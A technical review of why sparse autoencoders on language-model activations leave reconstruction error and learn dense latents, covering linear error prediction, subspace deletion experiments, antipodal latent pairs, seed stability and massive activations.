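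Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found a case where curvature seems to matter little. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares two or three numbers, it relies mostly on straight directions, although its activations for numbers also have curved structure. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) supports the curved view with linear classifiers trained on activations that encode a model's belief about the mean of a normal distribution. A classifier trained at one value of the mean worked only for nearby values, so no single direction could represent the whole range. The activations are therefore curved, but the classifiers don't show whether the model uses that curvature.

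Another objection is that manifolds may be combinations of straight features. *How to track your tangent space* notes that straight features can form curved structures if their strengths are strongly correlated. A circle, for example, consists of two perpendicular components with strengths cos θ and sin θ. If those components are themselves features, the correct SAE spans the plane, and tiling is a fault of training.

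Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that representations consist of a unique set of straight features. They found that about 70% of the features in SAEs with about 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. If wider SAEs merely cut manifolds into finer pieces, many latents from narrow SAEs should disappear as width grows. Some broad features did disappear at middle widths, but they returned at larger ones.

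These SAEs reconstruct text embeddings, not the residual stream. The other 30% of features could also include tiles. The uniqueness theorem assumes that every combination of features occurs, but on a circle, the latents for opposite directions are never active together. A circle's axes are also arbitrary, as in Bushnaq's example of a plane. Peng and colleagues' results therefore suggest that many features are straight, but they don't rule out curved ones.

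### Predictions of the three views

The circle also shows that a linear map from the activation should predict little of the error from curved features. The error points one way on one side of each latent's direction and the opposite way on the other side, so it reverses many times around the circle, and a linear map can't reproduce these reversals. The best linear map explains only a share E(n) of the squared error, which is 5% with eight latents and 1.3% with sixteen. A dense component that lies in its own directions is much easier for a linear map to predict.

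The table compares what each view predicts if it accounts for most of the problem.

| Test | Faulty training | Dense components | Curved features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a linear map from the activation to the error | It predicts error from missing features but little introduced error, and the predictable part shrinks as SAEs widen | It predicts the dense part of the error at every width | It predicts little of the error |
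| Delete the subspace that dense latents span, then train a new SAE | New dense latents form | Few dense latents form | Few dense latents form if the subspace held a common manifold, but error from other manifolds remains |
| Give the dominant direction a separate channel outside the sparse code | Other latents improve if that direction's large variance disrupted training | The latents for that direction disappear, while other dense latents and most of the error remain | Little changes, because one straight direction can't hold a curve |
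| Measure how the error affects the language model's output | The harm shrinks as training improves | The harm is widespread if the model uses the dense signal and small if the signal is noise | The harm is greatest where the model needs an exact position on a manifold |

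## What can be concluded from linearly predictable error

In October 2024, Engels and colleagues ran the first test in the table above (final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025). They fitted linear maps from activations to SAE reconstruction errors and found that about half of the error was a linear function of the activation. This is surprising because the SAE receives the same activation but doesn't use information that a linear map can extract.

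The researchers suggest that the linearly predictable half of the error consists mostly of missing features and dense components, and the other half mostly of error introduced by the SAE. Their measurements are convincing for the SAEs they tested, but their interpretation is less certain because several kinds of error can be linearly predictable.

### The two regressions

For the main experiments, the researchers ran Gemma 2 9B on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and recorded the residual stream at layer 20. They left out the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct, and kept about 247,000 activations. A Gemma Scope SAE then reconstructed each activation x, leaving an error e = x − x̂. The two regressions are

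‖e‖² ≈ a · x + c

e ≈ Bx + d

The first predicts the squared length of the error from the 3,584 numbers in the activation. The second predicts the whole error vector, so B is a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix. The researchers fitted both on 150,000 activations and used the other 97,000 to measure R², the share of variance the prediction accounts for.

At layer 20, R² was between 86% and 95% for the squared length of the error and between 30% and 72% for the error vector, depending on the SAE. Over all the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 SAEs in the study, the ranges were 70–95% and 15–72%. Wider SAEs had less predictable errors by both measures. A higher L0 made the error vector less predictable but its length more predictable. Simpler predictors of the error's length, such as the token's identity, the number of active latents or the length of the activation, did much worse than the full activation except in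 the first few layers.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the R² for the vector is an average over its coordinates, which can differ from the share of the total error that the map predicts. Suppose an error has two coordinates with variances of 9 and 1, and the map predicts 20% of the first coordinate's variance and 80% of the second's. The average R² is 50%, but the map predicts only 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 of the total variance of 10, or 26%. "About half of the error" is therefore a loose description.

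### What a predictable length indicates

Engels and colleagues attribute the first result to missing features. Suppose the error is a weighted sum of perpendicular feature directions of length 1, e = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …. Its squared length is then w₁² + w₂² + …, which isn't usually a linear function of e. But if each feature has a fixed strength sᵢ whenever it is present, then wᵢ is either 0 or sᵢ, so wᵢ² = sᵢwᵢ. The squared length therefore equals a · e, where a = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + …. With two features of strengths 3 and 5, for example, a · e is 9 when only the first is present, 25 when only the second is, and 34 when both are.

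The prediction remains good when strengths vary. If a rare feature's strength follows an exponential distribution, a linear function of the strength explains 75% of the variance in its square. For Poisson-distributed strengths with a mean of 1, Engels and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73, but their formula gives 0.90, or an R² of 82%, which supports their argument better. Real features aren't exactly perpendicular, so the researchers also predicted the squared length of an SAE's reconstruction, which is a sum of known directions. Each latent's weight in the fitted vector was close to its average strength, as the argument implies.

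If a dense variable's strength is Gaussian with a mean of zero, positive and negative values of equal size have the same square, so a linear prediction of that square explains none of its variance. The high R² would therefore seem to favour sparse missing features over a dense component.

However, the regression uses the whole activation, and the activation may indicate where errors are large. Suppose the error is Gaussian noise in 200 dimensions, with a variance of 1 per dimension in prose and 4 in code, and half of all tokens are code. The error's squared length is then close to 200 for prose and 800 for code. If some direction in the activation marks code, a linear function of the activation explains 96% of the variance in squared length, even though the error contains no features. The observed 86–95% shows that an activation indicates how hard it is to reconstruct, which could be true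 whichever kind of error is responsible.

### Linear and nonlinear error

The second regression divides each activation into three parts:

x = x̂ + (Bx + d) + r

Bx + d is the linear error and r is the nonlinear error. The mean squared length of r, divided by the variance of the activations, is the nonlinear FVU. "Nonlinear" here means only that this linear map can't predict r. The nonlinear error could come from features that the model represents nonlinearly or from ordinary mistakes by the SAE.

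At layer 20, wider SAEs with the same L0 had smaller errors, but nearly all of the reduction came from the linear part, and the nonlinear FVU barely changed. A higher L0 did lower the nonlinear FVU.

The table gives approximate error sizes for SAEs with an L0 near 60. The totals come from Engels and colleagues' fitted curve, which Shi and colleagues give as 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317) for n latents. The nonlinear part was about half of the error in an SAE with 16,384 latents, so the table keeps it constant at half of that SAE's error.

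| Latents | Total FVU | Nonlinear part | Linear part | Linear share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 50% |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.155 | 0.095 | 38% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.155 | 0.064 | 29% |
| Infinite (extrapolated) | 0.186 | 0.155 | 0.031 | 16% |

If the curve is right, about five sixths of the error floor is nonlinear. In Engels and colleagues' model, an infinitely wide SAE would have learned every missing feature, so the linear error that remains at that width estimates the dense component. This is about 3% of the variance. But this figure is a small difference between an extrapolated floor and a rough constant, so a modest change in either could double it or reduce it to zero.

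Curved features would also leave nonlinear error, but that error could stay nearly constant as the SAE becomes 64 times as wide only if the features were manifolds with many dimensions.

The nonlinear FVU is less clearly constant in other layers. It fell somewhat as width grew in two other layers of Gemma 2 9B (9 and 31) and in the two layers tested in Gemma 2 2B (5 and 19), although there were few SAEs from which to measure the trend. Short training could also hide a decline at layer 20, because if the widest Gemma Scope SAEs are undertrained, they add error that longer training would remove.

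Wide SAEs also tend to fail on the same tokens as narrow ones. For pairs of layer-20 SAEs with an L0 near 60, Engels and colleagues predicted the size of the wider SAE's error on each token by multiplying the narrower SAE's error by one constant. The predictions were good, though less so when the widths were very different. In a sample of individual tokens, the linear error shrank with width while the nonlinear error stayed about the same. Adding the size of the nonlinear error as a second predictor reduced the unexplained variance by up to 5%.

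These regularities could help researchers predict where a large SAE will fail, but they are weaker evidence about why it fails. In the example of prose and code, every SAE would have larger errors on code. Missing features could produce the same pattern, because specialised text contains many rare features and a somewhat wider SAE learns only some of them.

### Training SAEs on each part

If the linear error consists of missing sparse features, a second SAE trained on it should be able to find them. Engels and colleagues tested this with the errors of an SAE that had about 16,000 latents. They trained one SAE on its linear error and another on its nonlinear error, each for about 100 million tokens, by which point training had converged. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was about 0.54 for the linear error and 0.59 for the nonlinear error.

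Llama 3.1 70B then wrote explanations for 1,000 random latents from each new SAE and used them to predict whether the latents would fire on new text. Latents trained on the linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher for both weak and strong activations.

Both differences are in the expected direction but small, and the two parts of the error harm the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. The new SAE's FVU is also high. It left 54% of the variance of the linear error unexplained, while the original SAE left about 31% of the variance of the activations unexplained. Much of the linear error may therefore be dense. Alternatively, the missing features may be too rare to learn in such a short training run, since a feature that occurs once in a million tokens would appear only about 100 times.

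The medical SAEs that O'Neill and colleagues trained are better evidence for missing features. They left less total error than Gemma Scope but had a higher nonlinear FVU, so their linear error must have fallen by more than their total error did. The size of their error was also less predictable from the activation. The higher nonlinear FVU could result from their short training.

### A direction that the SAE misses

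Predictability alone can't separate missing features from a dense component. Suppose that activations have three dimensions, and that an SAE reconstructs the first two perfectly but always sets the third to zero. Its error is

e = (0, 0, x₃)

A linear map that copies the third coordinate and zeroes the others predicts this error perfectly, with an R² of 100%. This holds whether the third coordinate is a sparse feature with a strength of 10 on 0.1% of tokens and zero on the rest, or a Gaussian with a variance of 0.1 that is nonzero on every token. The variance is about the same in both cases, so the FVU is too.

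What the linear map needs is for the lost part to have directions of its own. At the opposite extreme, suppose that the lost part holds a share m of the variance, is uncorrelated with the rest of the activation, and varies along the same directions in the same proportions. The map then has no way to separate the two, and its best prediction is simply m times the activation (measured from the mean). R² equals m, and

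nonlinear FVU = m(1 − m)

If m is 30%, the map predicts only 30% of the error and the nonlinear FVU is 21%, even if the SAE perfectly reconstructs every feature it has learned. A dense component could have the same effect. With m at 18.6%, the error floor in the table, the formula gives a nonlinear part of 0.151 and a linear part of 0.035. These are close to the values in the table's last row, even though the example includes no introduced error.

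The formula also accounts for a synthetic test result that puzzled Engels and colleagues. They built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and simulated SAEs of different widths by leaving out different numbers of directions. As the number left out changed, the share of variance explained by the reconstruction and the linear prediction together traced a parabola, lowest in the middle. They had expected this share to stay constant, because the test had no noise and no introduced error. Random directions overlap throughout the space, so missing features vary along much the same directions as learned ones, and m(1 − m) is a parabola that peaks when m is one half.

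The researchers think random vectors are a poor model of real activations, and a more realistic check went better. They took reconstructions from a real SAE, whose directions they knew, and passed them through the SAE again as activations, masking some of its latents to simulate missing features. They added Gaussian noise to the input to represent a dense component, and noise to the output to represent introduced error. Their estimates of the dense component and the introduced error had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the corresponding amounts of noise, and only 0.10 and 0.14 with the other type of noise.

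This check shows that the method can work if missing features are arranged like learned ones. But the missing features are presumably rarer and more numerous, so they may overlap more, as random directions do. High correlations also show only that an estimate rises with the true amount, not that it is the right size. Finally, the check replaces introduced error with independent noise, which no linear map can predict, whereas real introduced error depends on the activation and can be partly predicted by one.

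Shrinkage can introduce error that is linear in the activation. If an SAE returned 0.9x for every activation x, its error would be 0.1x. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, so Engels and colleagues checked whether the linear map was only correcting for this. If it were, its predictions would have a cosine similarity close to 1 with the activations. They measured about 0.5, so shrinkage can't explain most of the linear error.

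Shrinkage may explain almost none of the linearly predictable error. A reconstruction that misses some directions entirely is shorter than the activation, even if every latent it uses has the correct strength. For example, missing 20% of the squared length makes it about 11% shorter. O'Neill and colleagues used a measure that allows for this effect and found hardly any shrinkage in the Gemma Scope SAEs.

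The cosine of 0.5 also counts against the extreme case in which the lost part shares all its directions with the rest, because the linear prediction would then be a scaled copy of the activation and the cosine would be 1. A lost part with its own directions would have a cosine of 0.5 if it held a quarter of the activation's squared length. The measurement therefore supports Engels and colleagues' inference that the SAE largely fails to learn some sizeable subspaces. It doesn't show whether those subspaces contain sparse features or dense signals, since part of either would end up in the nonlinear error if it overlapped even moderately with other directions.

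### Replacing the encoder

If the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error, a better encoder might reduce it. An ordinary encoder chooses the latents and their strengths in a single step, and the result may be worse than the best sparse combination of the same decoder directions, a difference called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible and well trained enough to find the best combination for every activation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an SAE has this gap if its encoder is a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity.

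The toy SAE with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8) gives an extreme example. Suppose the activation is (6, 1) and two latents can be active. The encoder values are 6 for A, 1 for B and 4.4 for C, so a TopK SAE activates A and C. Because these two directions overlap, the SAE counts part of the activation twice and returns (8.64, 3.52). Activating A and B at strengths 6 and 1 would have reconstructed the activation exactly.

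Gradient pursuit, which Lewis Smith describes in Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024), avoids this by choosing latents one at a time. It discards the encoder and keeps the decoder directions. At each step, it finds the direction that best matches the remaining error and adds it to the active set. It then adjusts the strengths of all active latents to reduce the error, and sets any negative strengths to zero. In the toy example, it chooses A first with a strength of 6. The remaining error is (0, 1), so it chooses B next.

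Engels and colleagues applied gradient pursuit to the layer-20 SAEs with an L0 near 60, allowing each token as many latents as the original encoder used. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but nonlinear FVU hardly changed. They suggest that gradient pursuit removed easy linear errors such as shrinkage.

That explanation weakens the case for their division of the error. A new encoder can't add directions to the dictionary, so most of the improvement presumably came from correcting introduced error. But the improvement appeared in the linear part, which their model assumes contains no introduced error.

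The experiment also suggests that the encoder is not the main source of the nonlinear error. However, gradient pursuit only approximates the best combination of latents, so a better search might reduce the error further. Finding the best combination exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general.

Even a perfect encoder couldn't correct wrong decoder directions. In a one-layer language model, Smith compared dictionaries from SAEs with different sparsity levels, replacing each encoder with gradient pursuit. The dictionary from an SAE with an L0 of 99 seemed to do best, even when pursuit used far fewer latents per token. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that an SAE with too low an L0 learns directions that mix features. The Gemma Scope SAEs in Engels and colleagues' test had an L0 near 60, so their dictionaries may also contain mixed directions.

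An SAE that learns the wrong directions can leave a large error even when the data is purely sparse. Shi and colleagues review an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained only about 67% of the variance, and only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match among the latents. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the other two failed because of their training. Packing so many random directions into 100 dimensions makes the task unusually hard, so the size of the effect may be different in Gemma. But *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* argues on theoretical grounds that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features fully unless those features are extremely sparse.

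Better reconstruction doesn't always mean better features. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark with 16,384 known features. On it, encoders based on matching pursuit, a simpler relative of gradient pursuit, reconstructed activations well but scored poorly on feature recovery. These encoders reduced the error by exploiting overlaps between features.

### Traces of other layers and known concepts

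The nonlinear error may contain signals from earlier parts of the model. Engels and colleagues predicted the error at layer 20 from SAE reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs added to it. They could predict 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total error.

The layer 20 reconstruction, x̂, predicted about 50% of the nonlinear error, partly because that error is defined in terms of x̂, as r = x − x̂ − (Bx + d). The results for the earlier components may have a similar explanation. The residual stream changes gradually from layer to layer, so SAEs at adjacent layers probably produce similar reconstructions, and the earlier one can partly substitute for x̂ as a predictor.

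Another way to look for missing features is to test whether known concepts can be read from the error. In *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect properties such as which of two people made a statement and whether it was true. Classifiers trained on the full activation gave the best results once the researchers switched to a more reliable fitting method. Before the switch, classifiers trained on the SAE error had been more accurate, which had initially suggested that the error might hold some concepts in a cleaner form.

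A concept that a linear classifier can easily detect in an SAE's error may still have a latent in the SAE. If that latent represents the concept at only half the correct strength, the other half stays in the error along the same direction, where the classifier can detect it.

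## Whether dense latents come from the activations or from training

Researchers can test where dense latents come from by altering the activations and training a new SAE on them. This test is more direct than those available for the sources of reconstruction error.

### Deleting the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues ran this test on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. The procedure was:

1. Train a TopK SAE on the layer's activations and find its dense latents.
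2. Remove from every activation its component in the subspace that those latents span. If the subspace consisted of the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, for example, the activation (3, 4, 12) would become (0, 0, 12).
3. Train a new SAE on the altered activations and see how often its latents fire.
4. As a control, repeat the deletion and retraining with an equal number of non-dense latents.

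The SAEs had widths of 16,384 and 32,768 and were trained on 1 billion tokens. At both widths, deleting the dense subspace left the new SAE with far fewer dense latents than either the original SAE or the control. The earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reported that no new dense latents formed.

This rules out the simplest training explanation, that an SAE learns dense latents whatever data it is trained on. For instance, having to use k latents per token does not by itself force a TopK SAE to learn a few that are nearly always on. The new SAE also had to use k latents per token on the altered activations, and it used mainly latents that fire more rarely.

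Longer training doesn't remove dense latents either. Their number stabilized within about the first 100,000 training steps. Stopping training too early therefore doesn't explain them, but a fault in the objective still could, since more training would not correct it. Shrinkage, for example, persists however long a ReLU SAE trains.

The deletion experiment changes the activations, but an aggressive frequency penalty can eliminate every dense latent by changing only the training objective. Dense latents therefore seem to need both a suitable subspace in the activations and an objective that permits them. What the subspace contains is still disputed.

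### Antipodal pairs

To measure how closely latents match up in antipodal pairs, Sun and colleagues gave each latent i an antipodality score:

sᵢ = max(j ≠ i) [cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)]

Here e is a latent's encoder direction, d is its decoder direction, and cos is the cosine similarity. If two latents have similarities of −0.95 and −0.98, the product of those similarities is 0.93. Two near-duplicates would also score highly, because both similarities would be close to 1, but the researchers found scores near 1 only for pairs whose similarities were both close to −1.

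The score rose strongly with density. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. The trend also appeared in a TopK SAE for GPT-2 and in a JumpReLU SAE for layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, so it isn't specific to one architecture or model.

The pairs follow from the rule that strengths can't be negative. Suppose a variable t ranges from −3 to 3 along a direction v. Since

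t = max(t, 0) − max(−t, 0)

one latent can represent the positive values with the direction v, and another the negative values with −v. A single latent could also cover the whole line if the decoder's constant sat at −3v, but it would then have to fire on almost every token. With a pair, the constant can sit in the middle, and neither latent needs to fire when t is close to zero.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, remove the restriction by keeping the k values with the largest magnitude, whatever their sign. In their main example, one latent is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". The method would probably merge most antipodal pairs, but the merged latents would be denser. If two latents each fire on 30% of tokens and never fire together, merging them produces one that fires on 60%. The restriction therefore explains why each line has two latents, but not why the line is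 used so often. Results are mixed on whether signed strengths improve reconstruction. Zhu and colleagues report that they do in four language models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found higher error than with TopK in both models it tested, and suggests that differences in training may be responsible.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* also reports that the two latents in a pair never fire on the same token. This counts against Gao and colleagues' guess that one latent cancels the other's spurious activations, because cancellation requires both to be active at once. The paper found that dense latents are unusually similar in direction to the SAE's constant vector. That makes sense if the variable has a large average value, so that the constant vector represents the average and the pair represents deviations from it.

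Antipodal pairs are good evidence that dense latents represent quantities that vary in both directions around a typical value. Such a quantity could be a single variable of the model, but a sum of many sparse features would look much the same.

### Latents and subspaces across random seeds

The workshop paper found that SAEs trained with different random seeds place their dense latents in similar parts of the activation space, although the individual latents vary considerably. This suggests that dense latents are not accidents of a particular training run. Other latents also vary across seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of latents recurred across seeds in an SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B.

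*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues, studies the same pattern in more detail. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a k of 64. They used the same data in the same order for every SAE, so the SAEs differed only in their starting values. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

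The average latent recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. About half of the latents were stable, recurring in at least 95% of those SAEs, and 8–10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Increasing the training data to 10 billion tokens still left about 8% unstable.

The unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones. For sets of equal size, the effective rank of their decoder directions was 59–65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with 80–81% for stable latents. They also occupied a similar region in every SAE. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one SAE did nearly as well on another, with an F1 score of about 0.7, compared with about 0.18 for labelling every latent unstable.

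The parallel with dense latents is only an analogy, however. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, less often than the stable ones, which fired on 0.44%. Removing the unstable latents hardly affected reconstruction, whereas dense latents survive training because they reduce the error. The subspace of the unstable latents is also large, at roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. A random subspace with 59% of the dimensions would contain, on average, 59% of any direction's squared length, so subspaces from different seeds would overlap considerably by chance.

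The Gemma Scope SAE for layer 25 has about 105 dense latents, which span at most 5% of the model's 2,304 dimensions, so a close match between the dense subspaces of SAEs trained from different seeds would be hard to explain by chance. Such comparisons still need a random baseline. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* shows that after short training, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders remains within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries.

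How much individual latents vary also depends on the objective. Gerasimov and colleagues found that only 0.3% of latents were unstable in a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty and an L0 of 62, although it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE. A likely reason is that the L1 penalty depends on the total strength of the latents, which changes when the axes rotate, whereas TopK only limits how many latents fire. The subspace may thus come from the activations while the choice of latents within it comes from training. (The latents along PC1 don't always follow this pattern: in Gemma 2 2B, two closely aligned with it recur in every run.)

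### Dense features or mixtures of sparse ones

The deletion experiment shows that dense latents depend on a particular subspace. A small example shows that this doesn't rule out Sun and colleagues' own suspicion that some dense latents are mixtures of sparse features.

Suppose that 200 independent features each appear on 1% of tokens with a strength of 1. The direction of feature i is 0.6u + 0.8vᵢ, where u is shared by all the features, vᵢ is unique to feature i, and u and the vᵢ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. About 87% of tokens have at least one of these features, so their activations have a component along u.

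An SAE with 200 latents to spare could reconstruct this group perfectly, using an average of two latents per token. If it has only one to spare, a latent along u recovers 36% of the group's variance, while a latent for a single feature recovers 0.5%. The SAE should therefore learn the latent along u, which would fire on 87% of tokens.

Deleting u removes the dense latent. The 200 features remain along their own directions, each still active on 1% of tokens, and nothing is left for another dense latent to represent. The outcome is the same as in Gemma, even though none of the original features here was dense.

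The stability of the subspace also doesn't show whether dense latents come from the activations or from training. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of 8 features. SAEs recovered the 80 features outside the plane almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 in the plane recurred in only about a quarter of runs, even though the learned subspaces were more similar across seeds than expected by chance. If every feature is equally likely to appear, each is present in 8% of activations, but at least one of the 20 is present in 84%. Sparse features alone can therefore produce a subspace that is usually active and that SAEs divide differently from seed to seed.

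If dense latents are mixtures, they should split once the SAE has enough latents and a suitable L0. There is some evidence against this. Dense latents appeared at both widths Sun and colleagues used, and the densest units in Anthropic's transcoder did not split even with 30 million units. But L0 may matter more than width. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, too low an L0 particularly damaged the latents for common features. It would therefore be informative to repeat the deletion experiment at several L0 values around 200, their estimate of a suitable L0 for Gemma 2 2B. Much higher values would be less useful, because too high an L0 also made latents mix features in the synthetic data.

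In the example, u does carry a dense quantity, the number of features from the group that are present. A later layer might use that number, and it would then be reasonable to call it a feature of the model. Evidence about a latent's function is therefore more decisive than evidence from deletion. Such evidence exists for the nullspace pair that regulates confidence, but not for most dense latents.

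### Whether the control was fair

Sun and colleagues matched the control by number of latents. They don't describe matching it by variance, and the two deletions probably removed very different amounts of variance. A latent that fires with fixed strength s on a share p of tokens contributes a variance of s²p(1 − p). At equal strength, a latent that fires on 30% of tokens contributes about 200 times as much variance as one that fires on 0.1%.

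The true difference is probably smaller than this, because deleting a sparse latent's direction also removes the parts of other features that lie along it. But the difference could still be large if a pair of dense latents covers a direction as dominant as PC1, which *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports holds 78% of the variance at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Deleting a similarly dominant direction at layer 25 would remove more variance than the entire control. Another workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, found that dense latents align with principal directions of variance, although Sun and colleagues' later analysis found little alignment beyond PC1.

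The new SAE may therefore have formed few dense latents because no remaining direction had enough variance to justify one. In that case, the experiment would show where the variance is but provide little evidence about whether the signal is inherently dense.

The control probably removed at least as many dimensions as the dense deletion, because two exactly opposite dense latents span only one dimension, while two sparse latents normally span two. Removing too few dimensions is therefore unlikely to explain the control's weaker effect.

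### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A better control would delete non-dense directions that together contain as much variance as the dense subspace. If dense latents still formed, losing that much variance could not explain the original result. This control may be impossible if the dense subspace contains more variance than all other directions combined. Researchers could then scale the dense subspace down to the variance of an ordinary subspace instead of deleting it, which would keep its information in the activations.

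Whitening does something similar for every direction by rescaling the activations so that all directions have the same variance. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) tried this on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. With TopK SAEs, the accuracy of detecting a concept from a single latent rose from 75% to 81%, while explained variance fell from 84% to 79%. The procedure would need a change to test dense latents, because it restores the original scale before calculating the reconstruction loss, so errors in high-variance directions still count for more. Gerasimov and colleagues tried a loss that largely corrects for this by giving those errors less weight. It could make latents more stable across seeds, but it substantially reduced explained variance.

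Whitening the activations would give a clear result only if dense latents persisted, which would rule out high variance as their cause. If they disappeared, the signal might still be dense but no longer be worth a latent, since each of Gemma's 2,304 directions would hold only 0.04% of the variance.

Neither test would distinguish a dense feature from a mixture. To do that, researchers could try to predict the deleted component from the strengths of the sparse latents in the SAE trained after the deletion. In the example with 200 features, the prediction would be perfect, because the component along u is always 0.6 times the number of features present. The prediction should be much less accurate if the deleted component represents a separate dense variable, such as position in the text.

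Some dense variables would still be predictable because they correlate with sparse features. For example, a direction for French text would be easy to predict from latents for French words. The way features' effects combine could help distinguish such a variable from a mixture of sparse features. In a mixture, each feature shifts the deleted component by a fixed amount, so the effects of two features add. If the component instead represents the language of the text, a second French word should change it little once the first has made the language clear.

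## What happens when the dominant direction is removed before training

In many models, the first principal component (PC1) of the residual stream has more variance than all other directions combined, which could have distorted the deletion experiment. A narrower test removes only PC1, trains an SAE on what is left, and then adds PC1 back. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan, reports this test for ten language models and shows how a single direction can make an SAE's error look much smaller than it is.

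### Massive activations and attention sinks

Most of PC1's variance comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Here, "activation" means a single number, not the whole vector. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. The massive values appear in only two of the model's coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or newline.

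The massive values hardly depend on the text. Setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B reduced the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages instead did not change accuracy, so the values are necessary but act as constants.

Massive activations are best known for their role in attention. Many attention heads put most of their attention on a few tokens with little meaning, called attention sinks, and these are usually the tokens with massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trace the connection in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. An early feed-forward layer writes the massive values into the residual stream. These values persist because later layers add far smaller amounts, until a layer near the end cancels them with values of the opposite sign.

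In between, normalisation makes the token's vector nearly constant. In LLaMA2-7B, RMSNorm would divide every coordinate of such a token by about 46, leaving the two massive coordinates at about 55 and −32 and shrinking a typical coordinate from 0.2 to 0.004. Attention heads therefore receive almost the same vector for this token whatever the text, which gives them a consistent token to attend to when no other is relevant.

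The exact trigger of massive activations is still under study. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they appear suddenly in one layer, and *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a single channel of the input to the responsible feed-forward layer controls whether they appear. Massive activations and sinks can also occur separately, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that changing the normalisation can suppress massive activations while the sinks remain.

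### How a few tokens can dominate the variance

A rare signal can dominate the variance if it is large enough. Suppose 1% of tokens have a component of 1,000 along one direction and the rest have none. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900. If all other directions together have a variance of 300, PC1 accounts for 97% of the total.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a similar result for activations measured from zero instead of from their mean. If one token's vector has squared length M and the other tokens' squared lengths add up to R, a single direction holds at least

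(M + αR)/(M + R)

of the total squared length. The number α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other tokens align with the massive one. When M is much larger than R, the share is close to 1 whatever α is.

A test of the causal link in Llama 3 8B removed what the first feed-forward layer adds to the first token. That token's vector was then at most about twice as long as the other tokens' vectors, the attention sinks disappeared, and the activations no longer collapsed onto one direction.

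### Why the most important latents change from seed to seed

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the middle layer of ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained each SAE on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, with k = 64 and four times as many latents as activation dimensions. At these layers, PC1 accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance.

They ranked each SAE's latents by importance, meaning how much the language model's loss increased when they set a latent's strength to zero. They counted a latent as recurring across random seeds if it passed the same test Gerasimov and colleagues used, a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

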